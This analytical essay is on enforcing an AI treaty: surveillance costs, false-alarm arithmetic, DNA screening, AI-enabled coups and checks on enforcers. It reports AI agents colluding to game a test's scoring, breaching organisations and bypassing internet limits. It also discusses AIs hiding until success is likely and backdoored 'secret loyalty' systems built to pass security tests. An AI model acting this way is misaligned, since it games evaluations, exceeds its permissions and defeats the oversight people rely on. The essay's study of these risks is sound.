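METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

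Anthropic's breaches also happened during tests, which the company had set up incorrectly, but they went unreported for longer. The earliest dated back to April, at least three months before Anthropic disclosed them. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

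OpenAI did better in September, when it stopped a training run after an agent got past the limits on its internet access. It then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The September case is the only one in which a developer clearly stepped in while the work that caused the problem was still going on. At Hugging Face, the agents could have completed a catastrophic act before anyone knew whose they were. But the incidents are a biased sample, because attempts that ordinary defences blocked would rarely make the news, and breaches that nobody has noticed are missing too.

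The agents were also an easier test than a reckless actor would be. METR's account suggests that the agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a high score and had no long-term plan to gain power. An AI system with such a plan would have more reason to hide, and might wait until it was likely to succeed.

Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) suggests how to respond faster, although it is concerned with much larger disasters. If AI systems get out of control by accident, for example because many of them start to coordinate, automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges would stop them before anyone had to work out what they were doing. If an AI is deliberately resisting, officials would shut down in stages the data centres, networks or power it depends on. They would have to remove every copy before restoring service, because the AI could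 start again from a dormant one.

Cutting off power or the internet could itself kill people. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to strengthen food, medicine and electricity supplies beforehand, so that officials would be more willing to order a shutdown. He thinks these preparations are politically easier than slowing AI development. They could also deter an AI that is weighing its chances of success.

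### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies can give defenders new models before attackers get them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers limit certain security and biology products to organisations they have vetted. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

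Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws illustrates what a head start could achieve. Suppose each side can find two of the ten flaws with its old tools. The attacker then has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If only the defender gets a tool that finds eight, the attacker's average falls to 0.4. Once the attacker has the tool too, the average rises back to 1.6, unless the defender has used its head start to find and repair the rest.

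How much defenders gain therefore depends on the length of the head start and the speed of repairs. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up with a paused American one, so the lead may be short. If developers then publish models of similar ability, attackers can run them on their own machines, where no company can refuse their requests. Organisations that take a year to install repairs would gain little from the head start.

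It is hard to measure whether restricted release has helped, because when somebody repairs a flaw in time, there is no attack to count. DARPA's competition shows that AI can find flaws for defenders, but not that defenders would repair those flaws before attackers caught up. The slow adoption of AI tools in critical services is a reason to doubt that they would.

Restricting access also leaves some defenders out. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats a June 2026 directive limiting access to the most advanced AI as closing a choke point, and argues that such pressure encourages other countries to find their own suppliers. A coalition that kept the best defensive tools from its allies could lose their protection and cooperation.

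Restricted release would not have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face or at the organisations that Claude models breached, because in both cases the developer was running its own agents in its own tests. Before a new model is released, protecting the public from it depends on the developer's controls and on outsiders who can check them.

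## How much surveillance would enforcement need?

Even with better defences, a coalition could stop some attacks, particularly biological ones, only by finding the attacker first. The best-known account of how closely it might have to watch people is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

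Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the crimes that nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People also have very varied motives, and no penalty deters a small group he calls the apocalyptic residual. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

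### Which dangers call for watching individuals

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The discovery would not stay secret, because other scientists would work it out. A government could ban glass and seize batteries, but broken glass would lie around for years and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. He considers it luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

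He calls a danger of this kind Type 1 and distinguishes it from three others.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Home-made nuclear bombs | Policing that stops people before they act |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear arms race in which whoever strikes first survives | Enforceable agreement between states |
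| 2b | Many people each gain by doing slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Agreement between states, then ordinary regulation |
| 0 | Responsible people use a technology with a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Mainly more caution |

To stop several reckless strategies, a coalition has to watch states and firms more than private citizens, because those strategies are not Type 1. Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligence, in which a developer must launch an unsafe system or lose its lead, as Type 2a. The illegal production of CFC-11 was closer to Type 2b. Pollution builds up slowly, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Watching citizens might make Type 2a dangers worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have relied on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting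 and persuading their people.

Police and treaties do little about Type 0. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because one form of lithium in the bomb contributed to the explosion when they had assumed it would not.

Whether a technology counts as Type 1 depends on how destructive it is as well as how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a germ that kills billions, a single success would be enough to devastate civilisation, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

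A coalition could try to reduce the number of people who want destruction (the "apocalyptic residual"), but Bostrom expects that halving it would cut Type 1 risk by only about 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that does not exist yet. Halving the supply of attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the new supply and the old one. If the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely, the chance of that is log₁₀(2)/6, or about 5%. If the range covers only three powers of ten, the chance is about 10%.

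### The High-tech Panopticon

For a Type 1 danger, Bostrom concludes that states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. How well that works depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from permitted activities.

To illustrate very close surveillance, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which one guard can see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software analyses the sound and pictures in real time, including the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" reviews the feed and can question the wearer or send an inspector, police or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with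 enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers. Encrypted messages would not protect a plotter, because the tag's cameras could record the screen. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of other ways people could use such a system.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, the system could cover everyone for less than 1% of world output. That would be about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of what the tags would cost. At that price, he thinks the system would plausibly save money overall by reducing ordinary crime.

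Bostrom writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because they are already well known. Near the end of the paper he lists several, including that despots could protect themselves from rebellion, majorities could impose their views, and people might become guarded and conventional. He concludes only that the hypothesis is one reason to want more surveillance and stronger global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against.

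### What AI has changed in the cost

Mass surveillance used to be limited by the labour it required. In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had many informers and about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people, or one employee for every 180 people. At that ratio, the world would need about 44 million employees, who would still watch most people only occasionally.

AI can do most of this work. In 2025, Google charged about $0.10 per million tokens (the units AI companies bill by) for images sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. A small image took about 260 tokens, so analysing one image of a person every ten seconds, day and night, would cost about $80 a year, and one every second about $800. Bostrom's $140 would pay for one roughly every six seconds, leaving nothing for devices, data transmission, sound or staff.

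Even at that price, there would not have been enough computing power to watch everyone in the world. Processing one image of each of 8 billion people every ten seconds would take about 6.5 quintillion tokens a year. That is roughly 400 times the rate Google reported in late 2025, when it said it was processing about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its services. Watching 20 million people this way would have taken about as much processing as all of Google's services. A rich government could therefore watch a small population long before worldwide coverage became possible.

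The price of analysis of a given quality will probably keep falling, since Puri found that the model size needed to reach the same test score fell about tenfold in a year. But a cheap model may still be bad at recognising a plot, because developers have very few real plots to train it on and an amateur chemist's garage looks much like a bomb maker's.

### How many innocent people would it flag?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, there would be 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people. Suppose a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else each year. It would catch 7,920 plotters and flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for each plotter caught.

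| Innocent people wrongly flagged each year | Number flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 |

Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. That ratio requires a detector with a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, and 800,000 innocent people would go to prison. He also mentions a policy of jailing anyone who seems more than 1% likely to attempt such destruction. Among people just above that threshold, there would again be about a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

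The table gives yearly rates, but a system that watches all the time judges each person many times a year. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of people every day, about 31% of the population would come under suspicion within a year. To keep the yearly rate at 0.01%, a system that judged everyone once a day could wrongly flag only about one person in 3.65 million each day.

The ratio of false alarms to plotters caught also rises as plotters become rarer. If one person in 100 million were plotting, a detector with a 0.01% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter it caught.

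The 80 plotters the detector misses in the original example are a bigger problem. If each can destroy one city, the world loses 80 cities. If each attempt that gets through has a one-in-ten chance of destroying everything, the world has about a one-in-4,600 chance of surviving. A 99% chance of survival would require a catch rate of about 99.999%. Operators can usually catch more plotters by making the detector more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms.

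A second check that makes different mistakes can reduce both false alarms and missed plotters. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests showing anonymised footage of each suspicious scene to 100 randomly chosen citizens and alerting the authorities only if at least ten think it needs investigating. Suppose each citizen has a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person and a 20% chance of recognising a real plot. If they judge independently, they will flag about 2.8% of the innocent people and 99.8% of the plotters. This cuts the 8 million false alarms to about 226,000, or 29 per plotter, while only about 18 more plotters escape. Operators could then make the detector more sensitive to catch more plotters and still have fewer false alarms than before. But the citizens all see the same footage, so something that misleads one of them will probably mislead many others.

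The number of false alarms people would accept also depends on what happens to those flagged. Bostrom mentions milder measures than prison, such as making only people on a watch list wear the tag, or barring them from buying certain materials and equipment. A public unwilling to jail 1,000 innocent people per plotter might still agree to deny them laboratory licences.

### What the critics dispute

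Robin Hanson's short reply, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), questions whether the danger is growing. He had yet to see a data series supporting the claim, common in the technology industry, that small groups could do more and more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than one living 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rises very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons are about as lethal as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

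This is evidence against a steady trend, but the hypothesis concerns a single discovery that could break the pattern. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from the record of past weapons. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the American chief of staff, said during the Second World War that the bomb would never go off, though he had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well.

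Hanson also objects to planning around extreme cases, which lawyers say makes bad law. He says it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against equally unlikely ones that call for less. He would search for overlooked drawbacks of strong governance as hard as Bostrom searches for benefits. This disagreement is harder to settle with evidence, because neither kind of disaster has happened on the scale they have in mind.

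Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. On this view, it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He held this view implicitly for most of his life but now doubts it. He thinks many disputes about dangerous technology depend on whether "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe, are possible. He says many enthusiasts for technology assume a friendly world without arguing for it.

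To show how a civilisation could overlook an easy recipe for catastrophe, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so somebody who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole planet alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. He also doubts that any easy catastrophe would already have happened by chance, because somebody who understands how matter behaves can find dangerous arrangements of it far more efficiently than random processes can.

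Nielsen adds that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of physics. A virus that could devastate one population might do little harm to another that is already immune. This supports building better defences, which could turn a vulnerable world into a friendlier one.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts Bostrom's framework but thinks Bostrom has neglected some remedies. He objects that the urn makes invention look random. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so he thinks researchers could map which technologies lead to which and locate the dangerous ones before anyone reaches them. He compares this to a car mechanic finding a fault among thousands of parts by knowing how they fit together. But a good map would also help anyone looking for dangerous technologies, and Bostrom notes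 that risk assessment can itself increase risk by producing dangerous information.

Ćirković also argues that surveillance could create the people it is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death, suffers persecution herself, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He fears that stricter policing would radicalise more people, which would then seem to justify still stricter policing.

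Ćirković's main example is fictional, so it does not show how large the effect would be, but a simple calculation gives the size at which it would matter. A system that catches a fraction c of plotters reduces the number who get through only if it multiplies the total number of plotters by less than 1/(1 − c). At a 99% catch rate, the number of plotters would have to grow more than a hundredfold for the system to do more harm than good. At 50%, doubling the number would cancel the benefit. His objection is therefore much stronger against a mediocre system, which is what a government is likely to have at first.

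Catherine Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, starts from the most favourable case, where well-meaning people run an effective worldwide system with democratic consent. Even then, she expects surveillance to make people less willing to form unusual ideas, which need some privacy to develop. It could also make governments feel safe and neglect other precautions. She doubts that many people want a global catastrophe for its own sake, and observes that very bad things already seem possible but rarely happen. Perhaps they are harder to do than they look, the people who want them are less competent than feared, or existing precautions work better than expected. Each explanation would weaken the case for watching everyone, though a sufficiently easy way to cause a catastrophe could make the first two irrelevant.

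### Watching choke points instead of people

Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and stricter rules for suppliers of biological materials. Governments could allow only a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. An AI treaty could similarly require that chips be tracked from the few factories that make them.

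A choke point reduces false alarms because the monitors check far fewer people. Suppose ten plotters need made-to-order DNA, and a million people buy it each year. A detector that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 1,000 innocent customers, or 100 per plotter. The same detector would flag about 800,000 innocent people per plotter if it had to find the same ten among 8 billion people. A false alarm would also do less harm to a customer, since a supplier can usually clear up a misunderstanding by asking what the order is for.

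Choke points are most useful soon after a discovery. Bostrom expects that some dangerous technologies would at first need specialised equipment and skill, so for several years the people able to use them might all work in one kind of laboratory. Screening those workers carefully would give everyone else time to prepare, though it would not remove the danger.

### Checks that reveal only violations

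Watching a choke point still exposes the business of everyone who passes through it. Several designs try to limit this exposure by giving inspectors an answer without the information behind it. In one approach Bostrom discusses, called structured transparency, several independent groups must give permission before the system operates, and each decision-maker sees only the information they need, with names and other details removed where possible.

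Some everyday checks already limit what they expose about uninvolved people. Brewer compares an airport scanner, which leads staff to open only the suspicious bags, with a search of every bag. She also describes a method that Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford developed for police who suspect one person of several crimes and want to know which phones were near every crime scene. Normally the police would collect the full list of phones from each place and compare them. With three lists of 10,000 phones, they could end up with nearly 30,000 numbers, almost all belonging to uninvolved people. The new method compares the lists while they are encrypted, so the police learn only the numbers that appear on all of them.

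Companies that make DNA to order can use a similar method. Many of them check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, such as parts of deadly viruses. But an outside screening service that saw each order would learn its customers' commercial secrets, and a published list would tell attackers what to look for. SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service, uses cryptography to keep both secret:

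1. The supplier's software cuts the ordered sequence into short overlapping pieces and scrambles each one.
2. Several separate servers, each holding part of a secret key, transform the scrambled pieces without being able to read them.
3. The supplier's software removes its own scrambling, which leaves a code that still hides the sequence.
4. A database of dangerous sequences, stored as codes of the same kind, checks for matches.

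If nothing matches, the service never learns what the customer ordered. When there is a match, the supplier can ask whether the customer has a good reason for the order, as a vaccine researcher might. Orders stay secret only if the organisations that hold parts of the key don't combine them.

Screening can find only what is on the list. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft showed that AI tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software missed many of them, and software makers updated their products in response. Screening also can't stop an attacker who buys from a supplier that doesn't screen or who owns a DNA-making machine without built-in screening. Even if 99% of suppliers screened their orders, an attacker who knew which ones didn't could still order from them freely. For a germ that could kill billions, Bostrom therefore considers it unacceptable for even one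 state to lack adequate controls.

Nielsen points out that provably safe AI, which some researchers hope to build, helps only if nobody else builds a dangerous one. He suggests aiming for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, using mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

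He is encouraged that abuses by companies like Apple seem rarer than he would have predicted in 2000, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans. The comparison is limited because Apple cannot arrest anyone. His stronger argument is that governments have usually built surveillance systems with little outside oversight and have rarely divided the work among organisations with different motives, so obvious improvements may remain untried. But he leaves the design of a better system for later work, and whether one could exist is an open question.

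None of these designs would solve the Panopticon's false-alarm problem. Freedom tags could, for example, analyse their recordings on the device and report only suspected plots. This would protect most people's privacy, but at an annual false-alarm rate of 0.1%, officers would still investigate 8 million innocent people a year.

The designs also work only if somebody can describe the violation in advance and it passes through a place the system watches. Bostrom's home-made bomb meets neither condition. Everyone owns glass, metal and batteries, and buying them reveals nothing. The only sign of a plot would be what somebody did with them at home, so the police would have to see inside every home.

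Surveillance that begins only after a warning might also come too late. Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how anyone could use a laboratory's published result to cause mass destruction. That could leave only hours or days to respond, but a system like the Panopticon would take many years to build. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving most of it switched off, although this would make it easier for a later government to turn it against its own people. DNA screening avoids some of this difficulty. Once suppliers have installed it, the service can add a newly discovered sequence within days, without watching anyone at home in the meantime.

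## Who keeps the enforcers in check?

The officers in Bostrom's Panopticon could catch a plague maker because they could see into every home, and they could watch opposition meetings just as easily. Less extreme enforcement has the same problem, because an agency that can shut down an illegal data centre can also shut down a newspaper's servers. A coalition therefore has to weigh the danger of abuse against the dangers that enforcement removes.

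### Seizing power with few helpers

Until now, nobody could seize a country without many helpers. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The soldiers were reluctant to use force against the lawmakers, who voted the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later. If a plot needs 50 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that all 50 go along is only about 8%.

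In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
- The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty. They would pass security tests and reveal the loyalty only after an army had deployed them. If such systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
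- A few people in a company or government could have sole use of AI that outperforms humans at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking. They could use it to gain power until nobody was able to stop them.

Copies of one AI system would probably all make the same choice, unlike 50 officers deciding independently. If the system has a 5% chance of refusing to join a plot, plotters who need 50 copies have a 95% chance of getting them all.

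An enforcement body would be well placed to use any of these routes. It would want the best AI for finding hidden projects and would have good reason to keep it from everyone else. Restricted releases, like OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, protect the public from criminals but also give a small group powers nobody else has.

A commenter on Davidson and colleagues' report adds that people who used AI to seize power would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power. They would have to trust the AI to carry out the takeover and could not easily have people supervise it. A coup by the enforcers could therefore cause the loss of control they were supposed to prevent.

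### Could a tyranny last for ever?

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that past tyrannies ended partly for reasons that technology could remove. In a post on Econlib (2005), he notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than 13 years, and that the Soviet and Chinese regimes became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He argues that a totalitarian state survives only if its next leaders still believe in it, but that to keep up with freer rivals, it has to let them see how other countries live, which weakens their belief. He therefore sees the main dangers as technology that solves the problem of succession and movement towards world government, which would leave no rivals to keep up with.

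*Stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes how AI might solve a dictatorship's succession problem. AI could help a dictator live much longer, or he could leave the army and the surveillance system to an AI that pursued the same goals after his death, with error correction to keep those goals from changing. He would first have to dominate much of the world and defeat resistance at home, and new technology could help the resistance too. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over about the next century.

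Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. The estimate comes from his chapter in a book on global catastrophes, which he quotes on Econlib (2008). He raises it to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1% if the number does not fall. He admits that this is guesswork. He also warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become an excuse for world government, though he says he has never lost sleep over it.

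North Korea is a partial counterexample to his account of succession. The Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years and passed power on twice, while bordering a much richer and freer South Korea. It did this by isolating most of the population and accepting poverty. Rival states have confined that tyranny to one country but have not ended it.

### One laboratory or many institutions?

Some people who worry about AI want whichever company first builds a powerful, obedient AI to use it to shut down everyone else's projects. They call this a "pivotal act", a single act large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He argues that no weaker act would work, because another developer could destroy the world a few months later.

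Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees that such an act would take enormous power, and concludes that no single actor should attempt it. Critch argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Other companies would fear an attack, or an accident during one, and would hurry to act first. A company planning such an act would also have to employ people willing to break property laws and cross national borders. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might copy the AI and use it against the company.

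Critch prefers to spread the work over many institutions. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. The process would happen in stages, and no single group would appear to be planning to change the whole world by force. He does not claim that humanity will manage the coordination.

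Yudkowsky answered by asking about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the devices. Somebody would have to monitor every computer and deal with countries that refused. He says he chose a frightening example to be honest about what any such plan involves, and that nobody can judge whether Critch's plan is less frightening until Critch describes it more specifically.

Another commenter worries that developers who care about safety will probably be slower than those who don't, so extra committees could delay them until somebody else destroys the world. This commenter distinguishes the chance that a project causes harm from the chance that harm happens anyway. For example, the American drug regulator restricted testing early in the Covid pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more damage. A third commenter replies that people looking for one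 decisive act overlook small changes that add up, such as a process that gets a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously.

Dividing up the construction doesn't make the finished system less powerful, as Yudkowsky points out, but it can change who can misuse it. If each government controls only the devices on its own territory, none can use them to disable another country's computers. But a rogue AI would then be safe in any country whose government refused to act, so this protection against abuse lowers the catch rate.

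The system could also go wrong without a dictator. A commenter on Critch's essay lists four ways a detector of rogue AI could fail. It could react to weak evidence and disable innocent people's computers, or wait for strong evidence and miss the AI. A precise detector would soon be out of date without updates, but updating it would give hackers a way in. An AI that got in could use the devices itself.

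### What careful people lose

Carlsmith thinks the best futures require a good deal of constraint on competition, but he also lists the risks of such constraint. The worst is full totalitarianism, and even milder versions could bring stagnation, incompetence, and the loss of cultural diversity. Enforcers might keep newcomers out, as a guild or monopoly does, and people might stop exploring and experimenting. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. A coalition that crushes every group that could become dangerous will also crush some that would have done good. Carlsmith adds that people tend to support central control while imagining their favourite version of it, but end up with a different one.

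The proposed AI treaty would cause some of these harms from the start. Besides the research ban, Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from AI, costs to industry and financial markets, and the end of America's technological lead. Exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars would limit the losses but not remove them. About 60 million people die each year. Nobody knows what share of those deaths more capable AI would prevent, but if it were 1%, to take an illustrative figure, a ten-year delay would lead to about 6 million preventable deaths.

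The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it after alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, and suggest that leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power, which would prolong the halt. The coalition might also extend the research ban to other approaches to AI, and would have to lower its limits on computing as training methods improved.

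Those extensions would at least follow from the treaty's purpose. But governments have also widened enforcement powers in ways that lawmakers did not intend. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States Congress passed the Patriot Act, whose Section 215 let the FBI obtain records for terrorism investigations. In 2006, a court that sits in secret accepted the government's argument that the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls were relevant to such investigations. The National Security Agency then collected those records, which showed who called whom, when, and for how long.

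The public learned of this in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents. By then, a power meant for particular suspects had covered almost everyone for seven years. An independent federal oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

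### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

An invented example shows how much risk of tyranny a coalition could accept. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without enforcement and 2% with it. Enforcement reduces the future's value by 3% through lost freedom and benefits. A future under a lasting tyranny is worth 20% of a free one, and one after a catastrophe is worth nothing.

Without enforcement, the future is worth 0.90 on average. With enforcement, it is worth 0.98 × 0.97 × (1 − 0.8t), where t is the probability that enforcement leads to tyranny. Enforcement is therefore better only if t is below about 6.7%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

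| Assumption changed | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Catastrophe risk without enforcement is 5% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophe risk without enforcement is 20% | 19.8% |
| Catastrophe risk with enforcement is 5% | 2.9% |
| Enforcement costs 1% of value | 9.0% |
| Enforcement costs 8% of value | 0.2% |
| Tyranny is worth nothing | 5.3% |
| Tyranny is worth half of a free future | 10.6% |
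| A catastrophe still leaves 30% of the value | 3.5% |
| Chance of tyranny without enforcement is 5% | 11.4% |

The acceptable risk of tyranny depends most on the size of the original danger. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% should reject enforcement at almost any risk of tyranny, because the lost freedom and benefits cancel nearly all the gain. Someone who puts it at 20% could accept almost a one-in-five chance of tyranny. Opinions about how bad tyranny would be affect the answer less, unless it is worse than no future. If living under it were as bad as a free future is good, the highest acceptable chance of tyranny would fall to 2.7%.

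The row in which a catastrophe leaves 30% of the value covers the possibility that some outcomes a coalition wants to prevent are not total losses. Carlsmith suggests that even a world of locusts might contain some consciousness, knowledge and variety, because agents that compete to build spaceships have to be intelligent. He still thinks it quite plausible that unrestrained competition would be really bad.

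The last row corresponds to Scher and colleagues' reply to the charge of authoritarianism. They accept that governments could abuse their treaty, since it centralises AI infrastructure and has officials monitor training runs and track researchers. But they think the present course is more dangerous, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to align the system, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give the world time to build institutions before superintelligence arrives. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

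This reply is weaker than it looks, because a tyrant can use a superintelligence only if it obeys him, and Scher and colleagues do not expect developers to solve alignment in time. Tyranny through superintelligence would therefore arise only if developers did solve it, in which case a halt was least needed to prevent extinction. Weaker AI could also help a tyrant, and the treaty would leave today's systems in use.

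If the chance of tyranny without enforcement were 1%, roughly 80,000 Hours' upper figure, the limit in the first row would rise to 7.6%. Enforcement could then make tyranny seven times as likely and still be worth it. Caplan's estimate is far above that limit for a world under one government (25%) and far below it for a world that keeps its independent countries (0.1%). The estimates cover different periods, so the comparison is loose, but it favours a treaty between rival states over a single world authority.

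Enforcement may also fail to reduce the danger as much as the example assumes. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* doubts that any familiar form of government would use mass surveillance to stop a deadly pandemic without doing more harm afterwards. The commenter thinks very good vaccines or protective equipment could stop the pandemic instead.

### Which safeguards have worked?

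Rivals can check each other. Under New START, American and Russian officials inspected each other's nuclear forces more than 300 times, even though the two governments distrusted each other. But the inspectors had no mandate to ask how either government treated its own citizens. The United States and China could police each other's data centres just as closely and ignore each other's political prisoners. They could also agree to use the treaty to keep everyone else weak. Mutual monitoring is therefore more likely to stop one state from dominating the rest than to prevent tyranny inside each state.

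Dividing authority within a state addresses that second danger. In South Korea, the president could order soldiers to the National Assembly, but he could not stop it from voting or dismiss the judges who later removed him. But a division of powers can exist mostly on paper. The secret court that approved the bulk collection of phone records normally heard only the government's side. It turned down 11 of more than 33,000 surveillance requests between 1979 and 2012, although it required changes to others.

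Arithmetic can help decide how many approvals to require. Suppose five authorities vote on whether to shut down a suspected project, and each has a 95% chance of approving a justified shutdown and a 20% chance of approving an abusive one.

| Approvals needed out of five | Justified shutdown goes ahead | Abusive shutdown goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost always | 67% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.7% |
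| 5 | 77.4% | 0.03% |

Requiring approval from four of the five authorities prevents nearly all abuse and blocks only about one justified shutdown in 43. Requiring all five, as the AI treaty requires a unanimous vote of its members on inspections, protects better against abuse but blocks more than a fifth of justified shutdowns. These figures assume that the authorities decide independently. A leader who appointed all five could get an abusive shutdown approved as easily as if there were only one authority.

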